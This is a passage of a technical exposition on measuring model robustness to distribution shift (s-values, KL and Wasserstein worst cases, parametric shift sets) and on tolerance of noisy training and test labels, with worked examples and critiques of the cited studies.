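The search for the smallest harmful shift has an earlier version in robust statistics. An estimator's *breakdown point* is the smallest share of the data that, if replaced with arbitrary values, can make the estimate arbitrarily wrong. In the earlier example of faulty measurements, a few bad values could move the mean any distance but hardly moved the median. The mean's breakdown point is therefore practically zero in a large sample, while the median's is about half.

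Accuracy always lies between 0% and 100%, so it cannot become arbitrarily bad, and an evaluator has to choose a level that counts as failure. Suppose a model classifies 90% of images correctly and the limit is 80%. Someone who can replace any of the images with ones the model gets wrong has to replace 10% of them to reach that limit. This figure is the same for every model with 90% accuracy, so it doesn't distinguish between them, which suggests a problem with such measures.

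### The s-value

Gupta and Rothenhäusler, in *The s-value*, ask how far a population has to change before a statistical conclusion reverses, such as the conclusion that a treatment helps on average. Let Z be a quantity whose mean is positive in the source data. The *s-value* is

s = max of exp(−KL(Q‖P)), over all Q under which Z has a mean of 0

The measure runs from 0 to 1. A value near 1 means that a small shift can eliminate the effect. A value of 0 means that no reweighting of the population can, for example because Z is positive for everyone.

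Searching through all distributions sounds hopeless, but a classical theorem reduces it to a search for one number λ:

s = min over λ of the average of exp(λZ) under P

The nearest distribution in which Z has mean zero weights each case in proportion to exp(λZ), where λ minimizes the average of exp(λZ) over the source. This reweighting is called *exponential tilting*. If Z is normal with mean 0.5 and variance 1 in the source, that average is exp(0.5λ + λ²/2), which is smallest at λ = −0.5. A case with Z = 2 then gets a weight of 0.42, and a case with Z = −1 gets 1.87. The reweighted distribution is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Its KL divergence from the source is 0.125, so the s-value is exp(−0.125), or about 0.88. If the source mean were 1 instead, the s-value would be 0.61.

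The same method works for a classifier. If Z is 0.2 when the model is right and −0.8 when it is wrong, the mean of Z is zero exactly when accuracy is 80%.

### Why equally accurate classifiers get the same score

Take any classifier with 90% accuracy and allow any reweighting of the data. The KL divergence between the reweighted and original data then splits into two parts. One comes from the change in the shares of right and wrong cases. The other comes from changes within the right cases and within the wrong cases. This second part does nothing to accuracy and is never negative, so the cheapest shift leaves it at zero. It multiplies the weight of every wrong case by 2 and of every right case by 8/9. The cost is

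0.8 · ln(0.8 / 0.9) + 0.2 · ln(0.2 / 0.1) ≈ 0.044

This formula depends only on the two accuracies. The result is the same whether the model bases its predictions on lungs or hooks, and whether its errors affect one group of patients or all of them. The table gives the smallest shift for other levels.

| Accuracy after the shift | Smallest KL shift from 90% | Smallest KL shift from 95% |
|---|---|---|
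| 85% | 0.012 | 0.070 |
| 80% | 0.044 | 0.140 |
| 70% | 0.154 | 0.324 |
| 50% | 0.511 | 0.830 |

The model with 95% accuracy withstands larger shifts in every row, but anyone could have ranked the two models by source accuracy alone.

In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved a general version of this result. It covers all *f-divergences*, a family of measures that compare distributions through the ratio of their probabilities and that includes KL divergence and total variation. When each prediction counts only as right or wrong, the worst-case error within any given f-divergence of the original distribution ranks classifiers exactly as their ordinary error does, apart from ties where the worst-case error reaches 100%. A developer who chooses training settings by worst-case error will therefore do a good deal of extra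 work and end up with the settings that give the lowest ordinary error. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the crude right-or-wrong loss and a set of permitted shifts that is too wide, and changing either can make the measure informative.

A finer loss helps because it distinguishes between errors. Suppose the loss is the probability that a model gives to the wrong diagnosis. Model J gives it 10% on nine tenths of the images and 60% on the rest, while Model K gives it 6% and 96% on the same two groups. Both models are 90% accurate and have an average loss of 0.15. Raising the average loss to 0.25 takes a KL shift of 0.154 for J but only 0.054 for K, because K's errors are more confident and so each additional one raises the average loss by more.

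A model can also withstand a larger shift if only certain kinds of shift are possible. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell from 93.5% to 86% when the mix of scanners changed. If only that mix can change, a fall of this size takes a KL shift of 0.75, but if the data can be reweighted in any way, a shift of 0.036 is enough. A model that scored 93.5% on both kinds of scanner would stay at 93.5% however much the mix changed.

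### Shifts in named variables

Gupta and Rothenhäusler restrict the shift in this way with a *directional s-value*. Only the distribution of a chosen variable E may change, while the distribution of everything else given E stays fixed. The formula is the same as before, but with Z replaced by its average at each value of E.

They applied it to an American job programme from the 1970s, in which 722 people were randomly assigned to take part or not. Taking part raised later earnings by an estimated $820 on average, with a standard error of $492.

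| Variable whose distribution may change | s-value | KL shift that removes the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Earnings before the programme | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Education | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Share of Hispanic participants | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Share of Black participants | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Share of married participants | 0 | none is large enough |

A KL shift of 0.03 is small, about what results from moving a normal distribution by a quarter of its standard deviation. Someone planning the programme in another city should therefore find out the ages of its job seekers before checking how many are married. Gupta and Rothenhäusler tested this approach by using one part of the data to predict the effect in another. Correcting for age, education and earlier earnings reduced the error, and correcting for all the variables reduced it only a little more.

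Sometimes the concern is a change in practice, such as how doctors order tests. Thams, Oberst and Sontag, in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, describe a model that predicts a disease from a patient's age, the result of a laboratory test, and whether a doctor ordered the test. The order helps predict the disease because doctors test sick people more often. If testing policy may change without limit, the worst case is that doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones, which no hospital would do. Searching for the worst subgroup of a set size does not solve this, since any size below 27% led to the same policy in their simulation.

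They instead define the shift through numbers with a plain meaning:

new log-odds of a test = old log-odds + δ₀ for healthy patients, or + δ₁ for sick patients

In the simulation, doctors order tests for 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones. Setting δ₀ = 1 raises the rate for healthy patients to 50%. A *parametric robustness set* contains all the distributions whose δ values stay within a chosen limit, and the evaluator looks for the one where the model performs worst.

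Reweighting source data to imitate each candidate becomes unreliable when a few cases get very large weights. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the loss with a quadratic function of δ:

loss(δ) ≈ source loss + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The slope g and the curvature H can be estimated from source data alone. In the simplest setting, g is the average covariance between the loss and the variable that shifts, among otherwise similar cases. For example, if the model's loss tends to be higher for patients who were tested than for similar patients who weren't, more testing will raise the average loss.

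One experiment tested a model that classifies faces as male or female. The researchers used artificial images so that they could generate the shifted data and check the result. Nine attributes, including age, baldness and lipstick, followed a known causal structure, and 31 numbers described how their frequencies could change. Within the chosen limit on the size of the shift, the worst shifts they found lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. In one typical case, the share of older women who were bald rose from 5% to 11%, and the share of young women with lipstick fell from 92% to 87%. None of 400 random shifts of the same size lowered accuracy as much. With a limit four times as large, accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on average.

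The quadratic formula predicted an accuracy of 86.3%, while the true accuracy was 87.4%. Searching by reweighting took about 200 times as long and found milder shifts, with a true accuracy of 88.9%. However, the quadratic approximation gets worse as shifts grow, and the method covers only shifts in recorded attributes. It does not cover, for example, a new camera that changes the images without changing any of those attributes.

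### Altered inputs and changed proportions

Reweighting can only make existing cases more or less common. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, also allow the inputs themselves to change. They use optimal transport, the idea behind Wasserstein distance, and charge for both kinds of change. Altering an input from x′ to x and its weight from 1 to w costs

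θ₁ · w · ‖x − x′‖² + θ₂ · (w ln w − w + 1)

A model's stability is the smallest average penalty for changing the data enough to raise the model's loss to a set level. The penalty has one part for altering inputs, weighted by θ₁, and a second part for reweighting them, which averages to θ₂ times the KL divergence. If θ₁ is infinite, inputs can only be reweighted, and the measure is of the same type as the s-value. If θ₂ is infinite, inputs can only be altered. Blanchet and colleagues keep 1/θ₁ + 1/θ₂ fixed, so lowering the penalty on one kind of change raises it on the other.

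The limit derived above does not apply to shifts that alter the inputs, even when answers are scored only as right or wrong, because making a right answer wrong requires moving the input across the model's decision boundary. Suppose two classifiers both have 90% accuracy, and the tenth of the images that are easiest to move across the boundary need a squared change of 0.01 per image for the first classifier and 0.04 for the second. Lowering accuracy to 80% by altering inputs alone then takes four times as much squared change for the second.

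In a toy example with two clusters of points, reweighting alone put most of the weight on a few points near the boundary, and altering inputs alone moved many points a long way. When both were allowed, the changes were more moderate. Blanchet and colleagues consider the combination the more realistic test.

They then compared three ways of training a small neural network to predict whether a Californian earns more than $50,000. Adversarial training uses altered inputs, while *tilted* training gives more weight to cases with a high loss. Both produced a much more stable network than ordinary training. Adversarial training did better when the stability measure put a small penalty on altering inputs, and tilted training did better when the penalty on reweighting was small. The same pattern appeared in data on health insurance and on deaths from COVID-19. A ranking by stability therefore depends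 on which kind of change the evaluator expects.

The threshold for the income model was high. Loss was the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, and stability was the amount of change needed to bring the average loss to 3.0, which corresponds to a probability of about 5%. A model that always assigns 50% to each answer has a loss of 0.69 on every case, and no shift of either kind can raise it. Its stability would be infinite even though, like the constant classifier, it is useless. Part of the advantage of the two robust methods could therefore come from lower confidence.

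The measure can also be applied to one input field at a time. When predicting income, both the neural network and a simpler model were sensitive to the field that records whether someone is American Indian. The network was 82% accurate overall but 72% accurate for the racial group where it did worst. Adversarial training raised the lowest group accuracy more when it altered only the American Indian field than when it altered all the racial fields.

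### Language models

*Stability Evaluation of Large Language Models via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, by Liu, Li and colleagues, extends this approach to language models, which requires a measure of how much rewording changes a question. The measure combines the similarity in meaning of the two versions, as calculated with another model, with the ratio of their lengths. The weights can change as before, to represent a different mix of topics. One language model proposes harder rewordings, and GPT-4 rejects those that ask a different question. Liu, Li and colleagues tested eight open models with 6 to 13 billion parameters on 1,000 general questions. The models' ranking changed with the relative penalties for rewording and reweighting, and with the error rate that counted as failure.

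The printed formula for the rewording penalty multiplies by the similarity, so it would penalise a close paraphrase more than a distant one. The stated aim is to penalise changes in meaning, which calls for something like one minus the similarity. The search also covers only the rewordings that the assisting model proposes, so the true smallest shift may be smaller than the one it finds.

A simpler approach is to raise the severity of a known change step by step instead of searching over all distributions. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) defines a *Collapse Point* as the lowest of five severity levels at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's starting accuracy. For a model that starts at 95%, the threshold is 76%. Golsefid expanded 100 grade-school mathematics problems into 4,473 tests of seven kinds, including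 paraphrases, typing errors, irrelevant sentences and conflicting instructions. The tests were run on four models, none of which was among the strongest of 2026.

The point of collapse depended on the kind of change. All four models collapsed under conflicting instructions. GPT-4o mini also failed when the problem contained extra text, which Gemini 2.5 Flash handled well. A Collapse Point describes performance on typical tests at each level, so it doesn't guarantee performance on the worst ones. Each combination of kind of change and level had only about 130 tests on average, which gives a standard error of around four points near the limit. For a model close to the limit, chance could therefore make the Collapse Point a level too high or too low.

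### Misjudging the size of the shift

Measuring worst-case performance requires choosing the distance in advance. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when that choice is wrong. It examines decision-making methods, two of which correspond closely to measures of robustness. *Distributionally robust optimisation* minimises the worst loss within a radius r. *Robust satisficing* accepts a certain loss at the source, then makes the loss grow as slowly as possible with distance. The Fragility Index measures similar growth for a fixed model.

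For the worst-case method, they prove that

excess loss on the target ≤ L · (distance from the target to the nearest distribution within r) + penalty(r) + other terms

where L limits how fast the loss can change. A larger radius leaves less of the real shift uncovered, but the penalty for caution grows. If the real shift is 4 and the radius is 1, a distance of 3 is still uncovered. With a radius of 10 the first term is zero, and the decision-maker pays for protection against shifts that did not happen.

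In one example, ten shops order stock before they know the demand. Average demand then rises by a fixed amount, and the planner knows which shops will be affected but has to guess the size of the rise. When the guess was far too low, robust satisficing gave the lowest total cost. When the guess was too high and early orders were cheap, the worst-case method bought so much stock that it did worse than a planner who ignored the shift. When early orders were expensive, the worst-case method did better than robust satisficing. It also did better overall in a separate simulation where the planner knew the size of the shift but not its direction.

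Overly wide sets were also a problem in that simulation. If demand may change in any way within the Wasserstein distance, the worst-case method gives the same orders as the ordinary one, so the researchers had to restrict the shift to changes in average demand.

When harm grows faster than the size of a shift, underestimating the shift can mean underestimating the harm by even more. Luo, Chada and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Diffusion Models under Distribution Shift*, analysed image generators that learn to remove noise step by step. The worst-case error over all distributions within a Wasserstein distance ε has one part that shrinks with more training data and another proportional to ε². They prove that no method of estimating the model from source data can avoid the second part. A planner who guesses half the true distance will therefore expect only a quarter of that part.

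### How far one prediction is from changing

A doctor with one patient may care less about average accuracy than about whether this diagnosis would survive a change in the data. Lassance and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, measure how far the distribution that a model has learned can move before a different class becomes the most probable for a given input. They define distance by how much a shift changes the odds between any two events. With p₁ and p₂ as the probabilities of the two most likely classes, the answer is

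robustness = (p₁ − p₂) / p₁

If the model assigns a probability of 90% to pneumonia and 10% to no pneumonia, the robustness is 0.89, because the shift has to change the odds by a factor of nine to change the prediction. With probabilities of 60% and 40%, the robustness is 0.33.

Lassance and De Bock tested the measure by discarding the least robust predictions first and checking the accuracy of the rest. On the datasets they show, accuracy rose for four types of model as they discarded more predictions, and the measure worked better than an older one designed for a single type of model.

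With two classes, however, this measure ranks predictions exactly as the model's confidence does. With more classes the rankings can differ. A prediction with probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1% has a robustness of 0.02, while a less confident one with 45%, 30% and 25% has a robustness of 0.33. In either case the measure relies on the model's probabilities, so a model that is 99% sure of pneumonia because of a hook gets a robustness of 0.99. The "change" in the prediction is also hypothetical, because a trained model gives the same output for the same X-ray at every hospital, and the shift would instead change which answer the model should give.

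### Worst cases that may never occur

Real shifts are not chosen to do the most damage, so a worst-case figure can overstate their harm. The two hospitals with different scanner mixes are a KL distance of 0.75 apart. Within that distance, the worst reweighting of the data would reduce the model's accuracy to about 48%, but its accuracy at the second hospital was 86%. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies models for tabular data, reports that some shifts changed the data without hurting accuracy in experiments on income and on diabetes patients returning to hospital. The size of a shift is therefore not a measure of its harm. Gupta and Rothenhäusler concede that worst cases can be "somewhat pessimistic", and suggest treating the shift as random when many small background conditions change at once.

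The objection is strong against an unrestricted worst case used as a forecast, but weaker against one used as a guarantee. If the model is still acceptable under the worst permitted shift, the hospital doesn't need to know which shift will happen. If it isn't, the evaluator can look at the distribution that caused the failure. It is much easier to judge whether more older women might be bald in another set of photographs than whether a KL divergence of 0.044 is plausible. Evidence about past shifts also helps. Gupta and Rothenhäusler cite Devaux and Egami, who collected reference values from surveys to show how much data usually change between settings.

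Conclusions sometimes reverse under a shift. In the job programme data, the estimated effect was a gain of $1,637 in one subset of participants and a loss of $848 among the rest, each with a standard error of about $660. The subsets differed in several background characteristics, and nobody had searched for a split that would reverse the effect.

Restricting the shifts makes the worst case more believable, but Thams and colleagues warn that the worst case will be too optimistic if the set leaves out changes that matter. For example, a hospital that let only the scanner mix vary would conclude that accuracy can never fall below 80%, the model's accuracy on portable scanners. It would then be unprepared for a site whose X-rays have no hooks.

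## Is tolerance of wrong training labels the same kind of robustness?

A hospital that trains its own pneumonia model needs a diagnosis for every X-ray, and some of those diagnoses will be wrong. Label-noise tolerance is the training procedure's ability to produce a good model despite these errors. The errors are in the training data, and the test data are clean.

Training on wrong labels can be described as a concept shift, a type of distribution shift, because the source has wrong labels and the target has right ones, while the inputs are the same. But the shift is between the records and the truth, not between two hospitals, and the developer could remove it by paying for better labels. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, use "robust" for a different property of a learning algorithm. They call an algorithm robust if the resulting model has a similar loss on a test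 case and on a training case close to it.

### Three kinds of label noise

Let y be the right class for an input x and ỹ the recorded class. The probability that ỹ is class j when y is class i describes the label noise. In *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, Hu and Ma (2026) distinguish three kinds of noise by what this probability depends on.

In *symmetric* noise, every label has the same chance r of being wrong, and each of the k − 1 wrong classes is equally likely. In *class-dependent* noise, the chance of an error depends on the correct class. For example, doctors might miss 30% of pneumonia cases but never diagnose pneumonia in a healthy patient. In *input-dependent* noise, the chance also varies between inputs of the same class, so doctors might miss faint cases more often than obvious ones.

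### What noise does to the error rate

Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, give a formal definition for two classes. Training usually means searching for the classifier with the lowest average *loss*, a number that says how bad each output is. Let f be the classifier with the lowest average loss on correct labels and f_r the one with the lowest average loss on noisy labels. Training with that loss is noise-tolerant if

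P[f(x) = y] = P[f_r(x) = y]

where y is the right label on both sides. The two classifiers may differ on individual cases, as long as they are equally accurate on clean data.

The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one, so that the average loss is the error rate. Suppose the noise is symmetric with rate r, and a classifier has a true error rate e. It disagrees with the recorded label in two situations: when it is wrong and the label is right, or when it is right and the label is wrong. Therefore

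measured error = e(1 − r) + (1 − e)r = r + (1 − 2r)e

With r = 0.3, true error rates of 10% and 20% become measured rates of 34% and 38%. The better classifier still has the lower rate, and this holds for every pair of classifiers as long as r is below 0.5. The classifier with the fewest errors on noisy labels therefore also has the fewest on clean ones. At r = 0.5, every classifier has a measured error rate of 50%, and above that the ranking reverses.

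If the noise rate varies between inputs, each mistake on input x adds 1 − 2r(x) to the measured total instead of a constant, and the ranking of models can change. Suppose half the patients have pneumonia and the doctors miss 30% of those cases. A case the model misses then adds 0.4 to the total, and a false alarm adds 1. Model V misses 20% of cases and gives false alarms for 4% of healthy patients, a true error rate of 12%. Model W misses 6% and gives false alarms for 12%, a true error rate of 9%. On the doctors' labels, V's measured error rate is 21.0% and W's is 22.2%, so a developer would pick the worse model. Manwani and Sastry construct a similar case with 16 points, where noise makes a line with four errors look better than one with two. But they also prove that if one of the available classifiers makes no errors on clean data, it remains the best under any noise with r(x) below one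 half everywhere.

However, counting errors is a poor basis for training, because a tiny change in the model usually leaves the count unchanged, so the count doesn't show which changes would improve the model. Developers therefore use smoother losses, many of which are not noise-tolerant. Manwani and Sastry show this with three points on a line, at 5, 10 and 11, of which only the last is positive. On correct labels, the log loss used in logistic regression puts the threshold between the classes at 10.5, which classifies all three points correctly. With 30% symmetric noise, the threshold moves to 9.9, which misclassifies the point at 10.

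They then trained linear classifiers on a small dataset of iris flowers with some labels flipped, and tested them on the same flowers with the right labels.

| Labels flipped | Error count | Support vector machine | Least squares | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.5% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 98.7% |
| 10% | 97.5% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 92.9% |
| 20% | 97.1% | 89.5% | 91.5% | 91.7% |
| 30% | 97.1% | 83.7% | 90.1% | 90.1% |

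Least squares is provably tolerant of symmetric noise for linear classifiers, and its accuracy fell by only 2.5 points between correct labels and 30% noise, while that of logistic regression fell by 8.6. But logistic regression was six points more accurate on correct labels, less than half a point more accurate at 10% and 20% noise, and equally accurate at 30%. As with drops in accuracy under shift, a procedure can look tolerant because its accuracy was lower to begin with.

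### Wrong labels in the test set

The same formula applies when the test labels are wrong. The ten-point difference between true error rates of 10% and 20% shrank to four points, and an evaluator would need more than six times as many test images to detect it with the same confidence. If the noise rate r is known, the true error rate is (measured error − r) / (1 − 2r), but this correction enlarges chance variation by the same factor as the difference.

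In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of test labels were wrong across ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. The rate ranged from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to 10% for a collection of quick sketches. An algorithm flagged labels that conflicted with a trained model's predictions, and five online workers checked each flagged case, or a sample of them for the largest datasets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it, and about half of the flagged labels were wrong by this standard.

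The estimate for ImageNet was 6%. Experts then reviewed a sample of images that the algorithm had not flagged and found problems with 16% of them, which would bring the total close to 20%. But most of these problem images showed more than one of the classes. Only 3.2% of the unflagged images had another label that was clearly better.

Correcting the labels left the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged, as the formula predicts for random errors, but the errors were not random. On the 1,428 images where the workers agreed on a different label, NASNet, a large network, ranked 1st by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models learn to reproduce the labellers' systematic mistakes. They calculate that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 in true accuracy if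 mislabelled images like these made up 9% of the test set instead of 3%.

Two features of the comparison exaggerate the reversal. No output can match both the wrong label and the corrected one, so a model that matches more of the wrong labels has fewer chances to match the right ones. The images were also selected using a ResNet-50, whose predictions supplied the alternative labels. This probably helped the ResNet-50, which rose from 20th place to 2nd, and may have helped the smaller ResNet.

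### A condition for many classes

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, extend the argument to k classes and to losses that a network can train on. Let L(f(x), i) be the loss of output f(x) when the label is class i. Their condition is that the losses for all possible labels add up to the same constant C, whatever the output:

L(f(x), 1) + L(f(x), 2) + … + L(f(x), k) = C

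Under symmetric noise, the label is right with probability 1 − r, and each wrong label has probability r/(k − 1). If R is the average loss on clean labels, the wrong labels together have an average loss of C − R, so

noisy loss = (1 − r)R + r/(k − 1) · (C − R) = Cr/(k − 1) + (1 − rk/(k − 1)) · R

The noisy loss is again a constant plus a multiple of the clean loss. When r is below (k − 1)/k, the multiple is positive, so the same model minimises both losses. With ten classes, training can in theory tolerate symmetric noise below 90%, because the right label is still more common than any single wrong one. With two classes and a loss of 0 or 1, the formula reduces to the earlier one.

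Suppose a network gives probability u to the recorded class. The *absolute error* is 2 − 2u, and its sum over the k possible labels is always 2k − 2 because the probabilities add up to 1. *Cross-entropy*, the usual loss for training classifiers, is ln(1/u), and its sum depends on the output. For three classes with probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, the cross-entropies add up to 4.8, but for three equal probabilities they add up to 3.3. The absolute errors add up to 4 in both cases. Label noise under cross-entropy favours hedged outputs because a single wrong label can give a confident output a very large loss.

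A model trained with a loss that fails the condition can still give the right answers. If the model can assign any probabilities to each image, cross-entropy is lowest when those probabilities match how often each label would be recorded for that image. With 30% symmetric noise, the right class would get a probability of 70%, so the model would still choose it. In practice, a large network is trained on only one label per image and can eventually fit the wrong labels individually.

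Ghosh and colleagues trained networks at several noise rates and tested each on clean labels, which is the standard way to measure tolerance. Plotting the results gives a curve of clean accuracy against noise rate. The table shows three points on each curve for symmetric noise.

| Data | Training loss | No noise | 30% noise | 60% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | Cross-entropy | 99.4% | 91.4% | 58.9% |
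| | Absolute error | 99.2% | 98.9% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | Cross-entropy | 78.1% | 56.0% | 30.8% |
| | Absolute error | 78.1% | 70.1% | 53.3% |
| RCV1 (news reports) | Cross-entropy | 91.3% | 87.4% | 79.1% |
| | Absolute error | 87.3% | 86.9% | 86.4% |

The theory predicts flat curves for absolute error. On CIFAR-10 the curve fell by 25 points, because the theorem describes the model with the lowest average loss over the whole distribution, and training on a finite set of images is not guaranteed to find that model. On RCV1 the curve was nearly flat but started four points lower. Even with 30% wrong labels, a developer would have done slightly better with cross-entropy on RCV1, so the level of the curve matters as well as its slope.

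Absolute error is hard to train with because it gives little weight to images whose recorded class has a low probability. If u is that probability, each training step raises the class's score in proportion to 1 − u under cross-entropy and to u(1 − u) under absolute error. Cross-entropy therefore gives an image at 1% about twice as much weight as one at 50%, while absolute error gives it about a twenty-fifth as much. The low weight is useful if the label is wrong. But at the start of training on 100 classes, nearly every label has a probability of about 1%, including the right ones, so the network learns very slowly.

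Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026) explain in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* that later losses are mostly compromises. One of them, generalised cross-entropy, is (1 − u^q)/q, where q is between 0 and 1. It approaches cross-entropy as q nears 0 and is half the absolute error at q = 1. With q = 0.5, the 1% image gets 0.28 times the weight of the 50% image. Hu and Ma found that such losses only delay the fitting of wrong labels. On the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, accuracy under generalised cross-entropy rose quickly, then levelled off or fell under several kinds of noise as the network began to fit those labels. A tolerance curve therefore also depends on when the developer stops training.

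### Synthetic and human mistakes

Most of these experiments use randomly generated noise. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, asked online workers to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with three workers per image. They published the new labels as CIFAR-10N, along with a similar set for CIFAR-100. For comparison, they generated synthetic noise in which each class was mistaken for each other class as often as in the human labels, but the mislabeled images were chosen at random. The table shows accuracy on clean test labels after ordinary cross-entropy training.

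| Training labels | Share wrong | Human mistakes | Synthetic mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | – | 92.9% | – |
| Majority of three workers | 9% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| One worker per image | 17% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| A wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40% | 77.7% | 86.7% |

Human mistakes in 9% of the labels did almost as much damage as synthetic mistakes in 40%, so the noise rate alone is a poor measure of how bad a set of labels is.

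Human mistakes are more harmful because they depend on the input. Wei and colleagues grouped the images within each class by similarity and found that workers mistook different groups for different classes, far more than chance would explain. They also found that networks memorised human mistakes more easily than synthetic ones, probably because people mislabel ambiguous images. If most people mislabel a certain kind of image, r(x) in the earlier formula is above one half there and 1 − 2r(x) is negative, so a model gets a lower measured error by repeating the mistake. This happened to whole classes in CIFAR-100N, where workers gave pictures of streetcars, shrews and pine trees one particular wrong label more often than the right one.

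The size of the gap depended on the method and the data. DivideMix, which separates likely mistakes from the other labels and uses two networks, scored 92.6% on the noisiest human labels, within 0.3 points of its score on the synthetic version. For CIFAR-100, the gap under ordinary training was only 1.2 points. Some of the "mistakes" in CIFAR-100 are also debatable. A picture of a man holding a flatfish has the official label "flatfish", but workers tended to label such pictures "man".

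The amount of correct data matters too. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) trained classifiers with up to half the labels wrong at random. At 50% noise, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 85.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 64.5% to 45.9% on a 100-class part of ImageNet. On the full ImageNet, with 1.28 million images, it rose from 73.8% to 74.8%. They attribute the rise to extra computation, since they trained twice as long at this noise rate to keep the number of correct labels seen constant. They report that the full-ImageNet result also held up with a fixed amount of training. But they introduced the errors dynamically, so an image could probably have a wrong label on one pass and the right one on the next. A doctor's mistake in a stored record is the same on every pass, which makes it easier to memorise.

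### Does the tolerance carry over to changed inputs?

The definition of noise tolerance doesn't cover new kinds of input. If a training procedure is so tolerant that it produces exactly the same model from noisy labels as from clean ones, that model will still rely on the hooks at the edges of X-rays and fail at the same hospitals.

The definition doesn't guarantee even that much, because it requires only equal accuracy on clean source data. In the earlier example with a lung number and a hook number, a model that gives the hooks a weight of 0.25 and one that gives them a weight of 0.81 are both right on 86.2% of X-rays in the source data. At a hospital where the hooks are reversed, the 0.25 model is right on 80% and the 0.81 model on 68%. A procedure that produced the 0.25 model from clean labels and the 0.81 model from noisy ones would count as perfectly noise-tolerant, even though the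 noise would have lowered accuracy at that hospital by 12 points.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, argue that noise can do this kind of hidden damage and even reverse the usual relation between ID and OOD accuracy. Their explanation involves *nuisance features*, parts of the input that are irrelevant to the task. The relevant features point to the right label, so a model can fit a wrong one only by using nuisance features. Suppose a model gives 100 of them weights of either 0.05 or −0.05. If each feature varies independently around zero with a variance of 0.1, their combined effect on the model's score is typically about 0.16, too little to change many outputs. A shift that moves each feature by 0.25 in the direction that lowers the score will lower it by 1.25.

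Sanyal and colleagues simulated this with one relevant feature and 299 nuisance features. Larger training sets raised both ID and OOD accuracy when the labels were clean, but raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy when 20% of the labels were flipped. However, they built the shift from the trained model's own weights, moving nearly every nuisance feature in the harmful direction. ID and OOD accuracy were negatively related when the shift was within about 45 degrees of the most harmful direction, and became more positively related as the angle approached 90 degrees. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly always close to 90 degrees. If the features in the 100-feature example moved in random directions, their effects would mostly cancel and the score would typically change by about 0.125.

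Their experiments on real images do not have this limitation. They fine-tuned about 400 networks to recognise five kinds of place in satellite pictures. In 90% of the training pictures, the region of the world was tied to the label, which created a spurious correlation. The OOD test used pictures from a later period.

| Training labels | Spurious correlation | Networks fit every training label | Relation of ID and OOD accuracy |
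|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yes | Yes | Positive |
| Half with added noise | Yes | Yes | Negative |
| Half with added noise | Yes | No | Positive but weaker |
| Half with added noise | No | – | Almost none |

In this dataset the reversal required noise, a spurious correlation and complete memorisation. When early stopping, stronger penalties on large weights or smaller networks prevented the memorisation, the relation stayed positive. With coloured pictures of digits, the relation was similarly positive at low noise rates and negative at high ones. A noise rate of 50% is higher than that of even the worst CIFAR-10N labels, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary datasets. Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns without adding noise, so noise is not the only cause.

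Tolerance of label noise is therefore different from robustness to distribution shift, but the two can share a cause. A network that memorises wrong labels may lose little accuracy on source data and much more on shifted data. Measuring tolerance only on clean source data will miss this, so developers should also test the models trained at each noise rate on shifted data.

### Noise in language-model training

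When a language model is trained, the label for each stretch of text is the token that comes next. Peng and Jin trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on web text and found that replacing half of these labels with random tokens raised the average loss on clean text from 2.87 to 3.59. They call this increase modest, but it means that the typical probability the model gave the right token halved, from 5.7% to 2.8%.

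Nearly all of the rise in loss would be expected even from a model that learned the corrupted data perfectly. Such a model would give each real continuation half its proper probability and spread the other half over the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which would raise the loss by about ln 2, or 0.69. The observed rise was 0.72. So the model seems to have learned almost as much about the language as it would have from clean text, and its most likely next token was probably the same in most cases. It would therefore look tolerant of the corruption if measured by accuracy, though not by loss. The result also required twice the training computation and batches twelve times as large, because training with the usual batches did not converge.

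The same arithmetic helps to explain a result that Peng and Jin call catastrophic. They trained image generators to produce pictures of a requested class and used a separate classifier to check the results. When half the training labels were wrong, the share of pictures that matched the request fell from 94% to 41% for CIFAR-10, while picture quality hardly changed. But half the training pictures labeled "cat" were not cats, so a generator that reproduced its data faithfully would match only about 47% of requests. A generator samples at random and so reproduces the wrong labels, which a classifier can ignore when they are a minority because it outputs only the most probable class. For CIFAR-100 the share fell from 65% to 17%, well below half its original value, so the noise did additional harm there.

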